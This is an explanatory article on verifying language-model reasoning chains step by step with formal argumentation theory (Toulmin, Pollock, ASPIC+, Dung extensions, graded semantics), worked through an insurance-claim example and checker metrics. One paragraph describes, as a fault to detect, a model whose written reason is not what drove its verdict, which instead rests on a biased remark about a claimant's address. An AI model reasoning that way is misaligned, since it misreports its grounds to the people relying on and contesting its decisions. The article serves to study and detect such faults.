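# Checking Language Model Reasoning Step by Step with Argument Structures

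## Reasoning chains and the parts of an argument

A reasoning chain, which some researchers call a trace, is the sequence of steps a language model writes before giving its answer. A step is usually a sentence or short passage in which the model states a fact or derives something from what came before. For example, a model deciding whether an insurer should pay a claim may copy the date of the loss from the file, count the days until the policyholder wrote to the insurer, look up the time limit in the policy, and then give its verdict.

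The simplest way to grade such work is to check only the verdict. This is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show whether the steps support the verdict. Anyone who wants to contest the decision, or to trust the model with the next one, needs to know that. One way to find out is to treat the chain as an argument, with premises, inferences and possible objections, and check each part. Philosophers and logicians developed most of the vocabulary for this decades before language models existed.

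### An insurance claim and four ways to go wrong

A small insurance case makes the vocabulary concrete. It has four arguments:

- A: The policyholder filed the claim 40 days after the loss, and the limit is 30 days. So the insurer should reject the claim.
- B: The insurer waived the limit in writing. So the limit does not apply to this claim. (B attacks A.)
- C: The person who signed the waiver had no authority to sign it. So the waiver does not lift the limit. (C attacks B.)
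- D: The damage is of a kind that the policy excludes. So the insurer should reject the claim, whatever the filing date.

Suppose the file contains the waiver and nothing against the signer, so that B holds and C does not. A model that gives only A as its reason still reaches the right answer, because D is sufficient for rejection, but A is a bad reason because the waiver defeats it. Checking only the final answer would not catch this error. The same reasoning would wrongly reject another customer who has the same waiver and whose damage the policy covers. If C does hold, the waiver no longer counts and A is a good reason again. Formal argumentation has exact rules for determining which arguments survive such a series of attacks.

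Four different things can be wrong with a chain about this claim.

It can contain a false premise. The model writes that 40 days passed when the dates in the file are 25 days apart.

A reasoning chain can contain an inference that does not follow. For example, a model might correctly find that a policyholder filed a claim on day 25, within the deadline, and conclude that the insurer must pay. But filing on time is only one of the conditions for payment.

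A reasoning chain can omit a ground that its conclusion needs. For example, the model may reject the claim for lateness but leave out the waiver in the file, or reject it as "excluded" without identifying the exclusion. Such a chain may contain no false sentences.

A written reason may also have played no part in producing the answer. For example, the model may set out D correctly but base its verdict on a remark in the prompt that the office rejects most claims from this address. Removing the remark changes the verdict, even though the damage is still excluded. This chain lacks faithfulness, and researchers have to experiment on the model to discover that because the text itself contains no errors.

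A chain can have any one of these faults without the others, and a checker needs different information to detect each. It needs the file to catch the false premise, but it can often spot the bad inference from the steps alone. It needs some idea of what a full justification would contain to notice the missing ground. Reading alone cannot show whether the stated reason is the one that actually led to the conclusion.

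### Toulmin's six parts

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts, a finer division than premises and conclusion. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays on Toulmin's model, describe how a speaker supplies the parts one by one in answering a challenger. The speaker first asserts a claim. The answer to "What have you got to go on?" is the data. The answer to "How do you get there?" is the warrant, a general rule that licenses the move from data to claim, and the answer to "Why do you think that?" is the backing for that rule. Warrants differ in how strongly they support a claim, so the speaker adds a qualifier such as "necessarily" or "presumably". If the qualifier is "presumably", the speaker may also have to state the conditions of rebuttal, under which the warrant loses its authority.

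Toulmin's own example is about a man called Harry, and *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) goes through it in detail. Argument A from the insurance case can be divided into the same parts.

| Part | Harry | Argument A |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The insurer should reject the claim |
| Data (or grounds) | Harry was born in Bermuda | The policyholder filed 40 days after the loss |
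| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | The insurer rejects claims that arrive after 30 days |
| Backing | The statutes on nationality | The clause in the policy |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalized American | The insurer has waived the limit |

The warrant is the part that people most often leave out. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which people and language models build arguments together from a set of documents, with the six parts as its data format. Its example is a city debating protected bike lanes. The grounds are that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries, and the warrant, often unspoken, is that safer infrastructure reduces crash risk. Someone can accept the injury figures and still question the warrant. Hitchcock and Verheij draw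 from Toulmin the lesson that an unstated link like this is better thought of as a licence to infer than as another premise. When a model writes "40 days, so reject", it leaves out a rule about claims in general, which further facts about this claim would not supply.

Toulmin also distinguished a datum from the absence of a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one possible objection. Similarly, the absence of a waiver is not a reason to reject a claim. A chain therefore does not have to list every exception that does not apply, but it has a gap when the file mentions an exception that the model does not address.

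In Verheij's account, Toulmin found ordinary logic insufficient because watertight arguments are rare outside mathematics. For example, someone might argue that Anne has red hair because she is one of Jack's sisters and all his sisters have red hair. This is conclusive only if the speaker can see all the sisters at that moment. Otherwise, Anne may have dyed her hair or gone white since anyone last checked, so the conclusion needs the qualifier "presumably". In a mathematical chain, the qualifier is always "necessarily" and there are no exceptions to list, so two of the six parts of an argument add nothing.

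A reasoning chain usually has more than one inference, but Toulmin's diagram shows only one. In *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, Bex and Prakken turn the model into a formal system in which the claim of one argument can serve as a ground of the next. Their basic unit has the form "Grounds, so (Qualifier) Claim since Warrant, on account of Backing, except when Rebuttal". They also let a whole argument support a warrant, so a dispute can move from the case to the rule. If the policyholder denies that the policy contains a 30-day clause, the insurer has to argue for the clause before using it. Pointing to the waiver instead challenges only whether the clause applies to this case. Bex and Prakken take this distinction between a rule's validity and its applicability from earlier work on law and artificial intelligence.

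### Three kinds of attack

A defeater, in the philosopher John Pollock's vocabulary, is a consideration that, if it stands, removes the support for a step. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, restates his distinction from the early 1970s between two kinds of defeater. Let P be a defeasible reason for Q, meaning that it normally supports Q but can fail to. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between P and Q, specifically that P would be true only if Q were true.

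Pollock's example is an object that looks red. If red lights are shining on it, and red lights can make things look red when they are not, then its looking red no longer supports the conclusion that it is red. But the lights are no reason to think it is some other colour, because red objects look red in red light too. Others had proposed a further kind, in which an argument based on more information beats one based on less. Pollock replied that every convincing example of it was a case of undercutting, and assumed that there are only two kinds.

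Both definitions concern a step from a reason to a conclusion, so neither fits a premise that someone merely asserts. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) also covers attacks on such premises. ASPIC+ is a formal system that builds arguments from premises and rules and then determines which attacks succeed. Its three kinds of attack are undermining, which challenges a premise; rebutting, which challenges the conclusion of a defeasible step; and undercutting, which challenges the use of the inference in this case.

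Their everyday example shows all three kinds of attack, and it also shows that the label depends on how much of the argument has been stated. A speaker argues that John was in London this morning because he was in Holland Park, which is in London. The inference is valid. Jan then reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which undermines the premise about Holland Park. The speaker responds with a reason for that premise, saying that he and others were jogging in the park and saw John. The statement about Holland Park is now a conclusion, so the same testimony from Jan rebuts it. Finally, it turns out that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan, a friend of his, has a reason to lie. This undercuts the step from Jan's testimony to John's location. The labels for attacks on a model's chain vary in the same way, because whether a sentence counts as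 a premise or a conclusion depends on whether the model wrote down a reason for it.

Modgil and Prakken allow no attack on a deductive inference or on its conclusion, so anyone who disputes the conclusion must find a fault earlier in the argument. In a language model's reasoning, this protection covers only steps that are actually valid. A model that multiplies two numbers incorrectly has not applied a deductive rule, even if it states the result confidently, and the step can be challenged because no rule licenses it.

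In the insurance case, a postmark showing that the claim was sent on day 28 would undermine A. An order from the regulator to pay all storm claims in the district would support the opposite verdict and so rebut A. The waiver, argument B, undercuts A because it removes lateness as a ground for rejection but leaves open whether the insurer should pay, so D can still settle the matter. C is harder to classify because its type depends on how B is written. If B rests on the general rule that a signed waiver lifts the limit, a signer without authority is an exception to the rule, and C undercuts B. If B instead included the premise "the signer had authority", C would undermine B.

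The word "rebuttal" has different meanings in Toulmin's model and in later work. In Toulmin's model it means an exception to the warrant, and the waiver belongs in that slot. A rebutting attack, as Pollock and ASPIC+ use the term, argues for the opposite conclusion, which the waiver does not do. Toulmin's rebuttal therefore corresponds to an *undercutting* attack, though this depends on how one interprets Toulmin. Bex and Prakken find him ambiguous because the rebuttal in several of his examples also seems to support the opposite conclusion. They settle on the exception reading with the help of a later textbook that Toulmin co-wrote. Verheij distinguishes five statements that a rebuttal might contest, including the data, the claim and the warrant itself. Current systems also use the term loosely. For example, the link that Vink and colleagues label "rebuts" may point to a claim, its grounds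 or a warrant.

A Toulmin rebuttal also states only a possible exception, so "unless the insurer has waived the limit" does not attack A by itself. Bex and Prakken count an attack only when another argument has the exception as its claim, as B does here.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

A checker could learn which exceptions to look for from the philosopher Douglas Walton's collection of common argument types, which lists where each type tends to fail. Walton and Macagno (2015), in *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, describe these types, or schemes, as stereotypical patterns of reasoning, each with a matching set of critical questions. Examples include argument from analogy, argument from sign and the slippery slope.

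Take argument from expert opinion. A source E is an expert in a subject, E asserts a proposition A that falls within the subject, so A may plausibly be taken as true. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, apply it to a medical examiner who reports that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. They list six questions:

1. How credible is E as an expert source?
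2. Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. What did E assert that implies A?
4. Is E personally reliable?
5. Is A consistent with what other experts assert?
6. Does E's assertion rest on evidence?

On Walton and Gordon's analysis, the questions about credibility, field, wording and evidence concern things that anyone who appeals to an expert already assumes, so the argument fails if one of them is asked and gets no suitable answer. But a critic who raises the reliability or consistency question has to support it, for example with signs of bias or another expert's contrary statement.

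This matters when a language model asks the questions, because it can generate hundreds of doubts with very little compute. If every unanswered doubt counted against a step, no step would survive. Toulmin warned in 1958, in a passage that Bex and Prakken quote, that argument could scarcely begin if people demanded credentials for every warrant at sight. Lawyers have also not settled how much evidence should be needed to overturn a presumption. Walton and Gordon describe one theory in which any contrary evidence is enough, and another in which the opponent must show that the presumption is more likely false than true.

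Each scheme has its own critical questions. In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) fill in Walton's templates with arguments from political debates. For the argument that people are pouring into the USA and Americans therefore lose their jobs, they ask how strong the generalisation is and whether other factors interfere. For the argument that raising the minimum wage would make the economy fairer, they ask about conflicting goals, alternative actions and side effects. The answers can support different kinds of attack. Verheij groups critical questions by whether they concern the scheme's conclusion, its premises, its exceptions or its conditions of use. These groups only roughly match the three kinds of attack. For example, Verheij puts the question about other experts under exceptions, but an expert who denies A also gives a reason to believe the opposite.

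The insurance case fits the scheme for arguments from rules, which Gordon (2007) wrote for legal rules in *Constructing Arguments with a Computational Model of an Argumentation Scheme*. Its premises are that there is a rule with certain conditions and a certain conclusion, and that each condition presumably holds. Gordon gives four critical questions, which also apply to a policy clause. The first is whether there is an exception, which here is the waiver. The second is whether some assumption of the rule is not met, for instance that the policyholder had received the terms. The third is whether the rule is valid, or whether the insurer had dropped the clause before the loss. The fourth is whether another rule excludes this one, such as a statute that suspends time limits after a disaster. Gordon puts the burden of producing evidence for an exception on the party that opposes the rule, while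 assumptions hold until somebody questions them. An insurer that relies on the 30-day limit therefore does not have to prove that nobody waived it.

### Measuring how well a checker finds faults

A checker of reasoning chains may be a person, a prompted language model, or a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. Researchers test a checker by comparing its judgments with existing human labels that mark each step as sound or faulty. They often use four measures for this comparison.

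Precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty. Recall is the share of faulty steps that the checker flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. AUROC applies to checkers that give scores instead of flags. It is the chance that the checker ranks a random good case above a random bad one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking.

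Suppose a checker scores eight steps for soundness. The four sound steps get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four faulty ones get 0.6, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.2. If the checker flags every step below 0.5, it flags three steps, two of them faulty. Precision is 2 out of 3, or 67%, recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and F1 is 57%. AUROC is the share of pairs of one sound and one faulty step in which the sound step scores higher, which is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. If the threshold is raised to 0.65, the checker flags five steps, including all four faulty ones. Precision rises to 80%, recall to 100% and F1 to 89%, but AUROC stays the same because the ranking has not changed. A checker can therefore have a high AUROC and still get a low F1 because its threshold is badly placed.

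## How formal argumentation decides which steps stand

When the only arguments are A, B and C from the insurance case, a reader can work out unaided which ones survive. But a model's chain can have dozens of steps, with objections to some of them and replies to some of the objections, so a checker needs a procedure that gives the same result whoever runs it. Most later systems build on the procedure that Dung (1995) introduced in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung started from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

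### Arguments, attacks and defence

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. One can draw it as a graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. Dung leaves out everything inside the arguments, so the insurance case shrinks to four letters and two arrows, one from B to A and one from C to B. The rest of the theory is a handful of definitions about sets of arguments:

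- A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *complete extension* is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible.

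Nothing attacks C or D. Every set therefore defends them, even the empty set, because there is no attacker to answer. This gives the calculation a place to start. Write Def(S) for all the arguments that a set S defends. Applying Def to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until nothing changes, yields the grounded extension of any finite graph. For the insurance case:

1. Def(∅) = {C, D}. Nothing attacks either of them.
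2. Def({C, D}) = {A, C, D}. A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B.
3. Def({A, C, D}) = {A, C, D}. Nothing has changed, so this is the grounded extension.

B stays out because C attacks it and nothing attacks C. A is in although B attacks it, which is what reinstatement means. Now take C away, as in the file that contains nothing against the signer:

1. Def(∅) = {B, D}.
2. Def({B, D}) = {B, D}. Nothing attacks B, so nothing can defend A.

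D stands and A does not, so a checker that ran this calculation would accept the verdict but fault a chain that gave only A as its reason.

The calculation sorts arguments, but a claim can have several arguments for it, so He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, add a second layer. Their system, LARA, is a language for writing down research claims with their evidence and objections. Its checker computes the grounded extension, then gives each claim one of four statuses. A claim is justified if at least one complete argument for it survives, and defeated if it has complete arguments but all of them fall. It is contested if none survives but some remain undecided, and a "gap" if nobody has given a complete argument for it. "The insurer should reject the claim" is justified with or without C. Without C and D it would be defeated, and a bare "reject" with no grounds would be a gap. The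 distinction is useful because a chain that gives a bad reason needs a different repair from one that gives no reason.

### When two arguments attack each other

Suppose that D depends on what caused the damage, because the policy covers storms and excludes rot, and that two surveyors disagree:

- E: The policyholder's surveyor reports that the wind tore the roof open. So the storm caused the damage. (E attacks D and F.)
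- F: The insurer's surveyor reports that the beams had rotted through. So rot caused the damage. (F attacks E.)

With C left out again, nothing attacks B, so Def(∅) = {B}. B attacks neither surveyor's argument, so it defends only itself, and the grounded extension is {B}. This extension contains no argument for rejecting the claim and none about the cause. The two preferred extensions are {B, E}, in which the storm was the cause and no reason for rejection remains, and {B, D, F}, in which rot was the cause, D stands and the insurer should reject the claim.

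Dung's own example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. The grounded extension is empty, and each of the two arguments forms a preferred extension by itself. Logicians call an argument *credulously* justified if it belongs to at least one extension of the chosen kind, and *sceptically* justified if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, D is credulously justified and B is sceptically justified.

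The grounded extension can be stricter than even the sceptical reading of the preferred extensions. If E and F both attacked an argument G, and G attacked H, then H would belong to both preferred extensions, because each contains either E or F and either one defends H against G, but the grounded extension would still leave H out.

The grounded extension is useful for checking a chain because there is always exactly one, and it leaves a dispute unresolved when the file doesn't settle it. But a single counterargument is enough to remove a step, unless something ranks the arguments. An unresolved dispute matters only if the verdict depends on it. With C back in the file, the grounded extension is {A, C}, and the insurer can reject the claim for lateness without settling what happened to the roof.

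### Turning a written chain into arguments

Dung's letters have no insides, so someone still has to decide what counts as an argument and where the arrows go. ASPIC+ provides rules for this. In its notation, argument A is the last of four:

- A1: The loss happened on 1 March.
- A2: The claim arrived on 10 April.
- A3: A1, A2 → the claim arrived 40 days after the loss.
- A4: A3 ⇒ the insurer should reject the claim.

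A1 and A2 are ordinary premises, which people can dispute, unlike the axioms that ASPIC+ also allows. The single arrow marks a strict rule, here date arithmetic, so anyone who accepts both dates must accept the 40 days. The double arrow marks a defeasible rule, here the policy's 30-day clause, and one should accept its conclusion unless there is a good reason not to. A1, A2 and A3 are sub-arguments of A4. Each step of a chain thus becomes an argument that includes everything the step depends on.

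The three kinds of attack now have exact targets. A stamp in the office register showing 26 March undermines A2. A regulator's order to pay rebuts A4. To allow undercutting, ASPIC+ names each defeasible rule, so the waiver can support the conclusion "the late-filing rule does not apply here". Nothing can attack A3 directly, so a policyholder who disputes the 40 days has to dispute one of the dates.

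An attack on a sub-argument also counts as an attack on every argument that contains it, so defeating an early step defeats everything built on it. The stamp attacks A2, and through A2 it attacks A3 and A4. Defending A4 requires an answer to the stamp, and any such answer also defends A2. Since a complete extension contains everything it defends, it cannot contain A4 without A2. A later step can therefore lose its standing without containing any mistake of its own, as in the accumulation errors that some benchmarks label separately. Defeating a later step does not defeat the earlier steps it depends on, so the waiver defeats A4 but leaves the 40 days untouched. The conclusion of a defeated step can also survive if another argument, such as D, reaches it by a different route.

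Engineers use the same principle in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe a tool that lets a reviewer attach a doubt to any part of the argument. The tool then treats that part and every claim above it as unsupported. They concede that one could argue for spreading doubt downwards too, since a flaw near the top may mean that the detailed work below supports the wrong claim. Similarly, if a model misreads a question, its later calculations may all be correct but irrelevant, and formal argumentation would still let them stand.

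Leaving nodes out of an argument graph is an easy mistake, and it can lead to accepting a contradiction. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) gives the example of an expert who argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, while a three-year-old says that it is not a Stradivarius. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the attack fails because the expert is more reliable. The expert's argument does not attack the child's, because its conclusion is about the price. A graph with only these two nodes therefore accepts both arguments, even though the expert's relies on the violin being a Stradivarius and the child's denies it. Adding the expert's sub-argument, "this is a Stradivarius", as a separate node fixes this, because the sub-argument attacks and defeats the child's claim. A checker that extracts only the main points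 from a reasoning chain can make the same mistake, so it needs to extract the intermediate conclusions too.

### Preferences and undercutting

The violin example depends on the distinction between attack and defeat. An attack is a conflict between two arguments. In ASPIC+, an undermining or rebutting attack becomes a defeat unless the attacked sub-argument is stronger than the attacker. Dung's calculation then uses the defeats. If the insurer has good grounds to trust its own surveyor more than the policyholder's, F defeats E, and E defeats neither F nor D. This removes the deadlock and, with C still out of the file, the grounded extension becomes {B, D, F}.

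Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preferences. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference. Even if the 30-day clause is the firmest rule in the policy, a valid waiver still stops it from applying. To save the step, an argument must attack the undercutter, as C does.

ASPIC+ accepts whatever ranking its user supplies, but people can dispute the ranking. Prakken's course reader *Computational Argumentation* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper that wants to report on a politician's illness. One speaker argues that newspapers may not publish private information against a person's will. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister whose work the disease might affect, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. Each accepts all of the other's premises, so the arguments are deadlocked.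 The first speaker then argues that privacy takes priority because the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work. This new argument is about which principle is stronger, and an opponent could attack it like any other.

### Weakest link and last link

An argument can chain together several rules of different strength, so ranking the rules does not by itself rank the arguments. ASPIC+ has two standard ways to derive the second ranking from the first. Under the *weakest-link* rule, an argument is as strong as its weakest element. *Weakest Link in Formal Argumentation* (Chen, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to Pollock's work of 1995. Under the *last-link* rule, two arguments are compared only on their last defeasible inferences, or on their premises if neither contains a defeasible inference.

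Modgil and Prakken show the difference with the example of a person who was born in Scotland and loves fitness. Being born in Scotland suggests that he is Scottish, and being Scottish suggests that he likes whisky. Loving fitness suggests that he does not. These three rules have priorities 1, 3 and 2, in that order, where a higher number means a stronger rule. The premise about his birthplace is less certain than the one about fitness.

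| Argument | Priorities of its rules | Strength by weakest link | Strength by last link |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes whisky | 1, then 3 | 1 | 3 |
| He does not like whisky | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Which argument wins | | He does not like whisky | He likes whisky |

Here the weakest-link verdict seems right, because any doubt about whether he is Scottish carries over to whether he likes whisky. Modgil and Prakken then give a second example with the same structure and priorities, in which a professor snores in the library. Under its rules, snoring counts as misbehaviour, people who misbehave lose access, and professors keep access. Many people favour the last-link verdict in this case, that the professor loses access, because the conflict is between the two rules about access and has no bearing on whether snoring is misbehaviour. Modgil and Prakken report the view, based on such examples, that weakest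 link suits reasoning about facts and last link suits reasoning about legal and other norms.

Many chains contain both. Suppose a neighbour's casual remark suggests that the beams were rotten (priority 1), the policy tells the insurer to reject claims for rot (priority 3), and a regulator's guideline tells insurers to pay claims from the storm district (priority 2). Under last link, the insurer rejects the claim because the policy clause outranks the guideline, however thin the evidence of rot. Under weakest link, the insurer follows the guideline because the case for rejection depends on the neighbour's remark, which has the lowest priority. If a chain starts with a model's own guesses about the facts, weakest link seems safer, since last link lets a strong final rule make up for a poor early guess.

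An argument usually has several rules and premises, so one also needs a way to compare sets of them. Modgil and Prakken define two. Under the *elitist* comparison, which the table uses, a set is weaker if at least one of its members is weaker than every member of the other set. Under the *democratic* comparison, a set is weaker if each of its members is weaker than some member of the other set. Combined with weakest link, the democratic comparison ranks neither whisky argument above the other, so they defeat each other and the grounded extension contains neither conclusion.

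Chen and colleagues also show that weakest link has several versions. Suppose two rival conclusions depend on the same weak step, with priority 1, and then use different rules, with priorities 3 and 2. Pollock's version gives both arguments strength 1, so neither wins. A later version ignores the steps they share, so the argument using the priority 3 rule wins. This case is likely to be common, because rival conclusions within one chain often share their early steps. Weakest link also seems harder to apply than last link, since most of the language models tested in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) did worse under it.

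### What the theory guarantees

A procedure for accepting steps would be of little use if the accepted steps could contradict one another. Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ has four properties, which the field calls rationality postulates. They hold for every complete extension, and so for the grounded and preferred extensions as well:

- *Sub-argument closure*: if an argument is in the extension, so are all its sub-arguments.
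- *Closure under strict rules*: whatever follows by strict rules from accepted conclusions is also an accepted conclusion.
- *Direct consistency*: no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

The proofs require the axioms to be consistent and the ranking of arguments to be reasonable. In a reasonable ranking, among other things, an argument with no fallible part outranks every argument that has one, and adding a strict step to an argument does not change its strength. The weakest-link and last-link rankings both qualify. The strict rules must also be closed under transposition, which means that if "p, so q" is a strict rule, then "not q, so not p" must be one too.

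One of Modgil and Prakken's examples shows why the last condition matters. A man wears a ring, so he is presumably married. He is also a party animal, so he is presumably a bachelor, and this second rule is stronger. A strict rule states that married people are not bachelors, but the reverse rule, that bachelors are not married, is missing. The argument from the ring then leads to "he is not a bachelor", which attacks the party argument but is too weak to defeat it. Nothing attacks the argument from the ring, so every argument survives and the extension contains both "he is a bachelor" and "he is not a bachelor". Adding the reverse rule extends the party argument to "he is not married", which defeats the argument from the ring.

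The same example shows why ASPIC+ bans attacks on strict conclusions. If it allowed them, and the two defeasible rules were equally strong, "he is married" and "he is a bachelor" could sit in one extension, because each would counter the objection that follows from the other. The set would pass the direct test, since neither sentence is the negation of the other, but fail the indirect one. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, point out that the ban can give odd results when people argue in dialogue, and describe variants of ASPIC+ that relax it.

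Cramer and Friese also treat two newer postulates, non-interference and crash-resistance, which require that two unrelated bodies of information do not affect each other when combined. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so if a system's strict rules include all of classical logic, the surveyors' dispute about rot could generate an argument against the claim's arrival date. Earlier work had shown non-interference for ASPIC+ without undercutting and with a ranking that covers every pair. Cramer and Friese's variant includes undercutting and preferences, and satisfies all five postulates on their list under a form of preferred semantics. They also found an error in the proof for one of its predecessors, so the guarantees may not survive even small changes to the definitions.

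### What has to come from elsewhere

All of these results take the arguments and attacks as given. A person or model first has to read the chain, split it into premises and inferences, decide which rules are strict and identify the attacks. If that reading turns "the insurer may reject late claims" into "the insurer must reject late claims", the calculation still runs normally. An extension can also be consistent but rest on a wrong date. He and Liu say explicitly that their checker does not establish that a formal claim matches the sentence it stands for, or that a measurement is accurate.

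The list of objections also comes from outside the calculation. In the insurance case, whether A stood depended on whether somebody had put C into the graph, and the calculation was correct both times. In Prakken's terms, new information never stops an argument from being an argument, but it can bring in stronger counterarguments, so any verdict holds only for the objections raised so far. Even an objection already on record may have no effect. The main example in He and Liu is a report that a new method improves accuracy, with a record of a failed experiment in which the improvement vanished on different data. In LARA, the failed experiment counts against the claim only once somebody declares it as an attack on a particular inference. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, and leave the search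 for defeaters to separate work. For a model's chain, critical questions are a way to carry out this search.

### Can anyone attack a mathematical step?

Much research on reasoning chains concerns mathematics, where formal argumentation may look pointless. The steps of a proof are strict, so ASPIC+ allows attacks only on the premises. If the premises are just the facts stated in the problem, nobody will dispute them either. The graph then has no arrows, so Dung's calculation puts every argument in the grounded extension.

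Steps in a proof can follow by strict rules, but a model's slip such as "17 × 24 = 418" does not. The checker has only the model's output to go on, and accepting a claim because a source made it is a defeasible inference. Modgil and Prakken treat human sources this way. They formalise "the witness remembers seeing it, so the witness saw it" as a defeasible rule, and evidence that the witness has since looked at newspaper pictures of the event undercuts it. "The model wrote that the product is 418, so it is 418" has the same form. A calculator result of 408 rebuts it, and evidence that the model often gets products of this size wrong undercuts it.

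The reply is stronger when steps are longer. Modgil and Prakken mention that a user of ASPIC+ can admit every valid inference of classical logic as a strict rule, so a single step can replace a deduction of any length. They consider this close to how people reason, because people often summarise several deductions in one step. But to know whether such a step is among the strict rules, someone must first construct the proof it skips. Until then, a model's "it follows that" is an unverified claim that the step is strict.

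Existing systems deal with this in two ways. Bloomfield and colleagues want every step of an assurance case to be deductive, but they let a reviewer attach a defeater to any step's justification, such as "I do not believe this narrative justification". He and Liu give a step strict status only after a separate program has rechecked it. In their accuracy example, the program certifies that the old method's score of 0.71 is less than the new method's 0.74. That comparison stands throughout. The claim that the new method is better starts as a gap, because its authors have not shown that the result holds on other data. Once they supply that evidence and declare the failed experiment as an attack on the claim, the claim is defeated.

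The objection still partly holds where a calculator or proof checker can test every step, because the tool finds the wrong step by itself and the argument graph adds only the list of later steps that must be rejected with it. The graph is more useful where a chain of reasoning moves between words and formulas. For example, "a third of the remaining apples" could mean a third of 12 or a third of 18, depending on how one reads the problem, and a calculator will confirm the arithmetic either way.

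## How graded argumentation gives each step a strength

In the grounded extension, an undefeated objection removes a step completely. If no argument defeats B, argument A is out, whether the waiver is a signed letter or a half-remembered phone call. Ranking the arguments doesn't help, because B is an undercutting attack. Graded argumentation instead gives every argument a number between 0 and 1, so an objection lowers a step's strength by a little or a lot, depending on how strong the objection is.

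The usual structure is a quantitative bipolar framework, which consists of a set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them (hence "bipolar"), and a base score for each argument, which is its strength before counting attacks and supports. A graded semantics is a formula that turns the base scores into final strengths. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) build such frameworks with a language model. The model writes short arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a base score. A fixed formula then computes the claim's strength, and their system, ArgLLMs, returns "true" if the result is above 0.5.

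### The two formulas

Two semantics dominate this work: DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), from 2016, and quadratic energy, from 2018. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, write both in a common form. Take an argument with base score b, supporters of strength s₁, s₂, … and attackers of strength t₁, t₂, …. The first step is to work out the total support S and the total attack T:

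- DF-QuAD: S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)… and T = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…
- Quadratic energy: S = s₁ + s₂ + … and T = t₁ + t₂ + …

An empty total is 0. The difference between the totals then moves the base score up towards 1 or down towards 0:

- If S ≥ T, strength = b + (1 − b) × h(S − T).
- If T > S, strength = b − b × h(T − S).

In DF-QuAD, h(x) is x. In quadratic energy, h(x) = x² ÷ (1 + x²), which is very small for small differences and approaches 1 for large ones.

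Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.7 and one attacker at 0.6. Under both semantics, S − T is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. In quadratic energy, h(0.1) = 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.0099, so the final strength is about 0.505.

For a longer graph, the calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the claim. Let A, B and C from the insurance case have base scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so that the doubt about the signer's authority is weak. C attacks B, and B attacks A:

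| Base score of C | A under DF-QuAD | A under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| No C in the graph | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Reinstatement is now a matter of degree. Under DF-QuAD, the weak doubt restores part of A's strength, and a fully certain C restores all of it. Under quadratic energy, even a fully certain C leaves B with half its base score, so A never gets back to 0.8.

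The formulas can also settle some disputes that the grounded extension leaves open. If the two surveyors' arguments attack each other and have base scores of 0.8 and 0.6, repeating the DF-QuAD update until the strengths stop changing gives 0.62 and 0.23. But if both base scores are 1, the strengths switch together between 1 and 0 forever. Yin and colleagues note that such failures occur only in graphs with loops, and that changing the strengths continuously instead of in jumps has fixed every known case.

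### What happens at a threshold

In the example with one supporter and one attacker, both semantics put the claim above 0.5, so they give the same verdict. Their verdicts always match when the base score is 0.5 and each side has at most one argument, because only the sign of S − T matters. The attacker's strength would have to rise above 0.7 to change either verdict. The same change in the evidence therefore overturns both, even though a claim strength of 0.505 is closer to 0.5 than one of 0.55.

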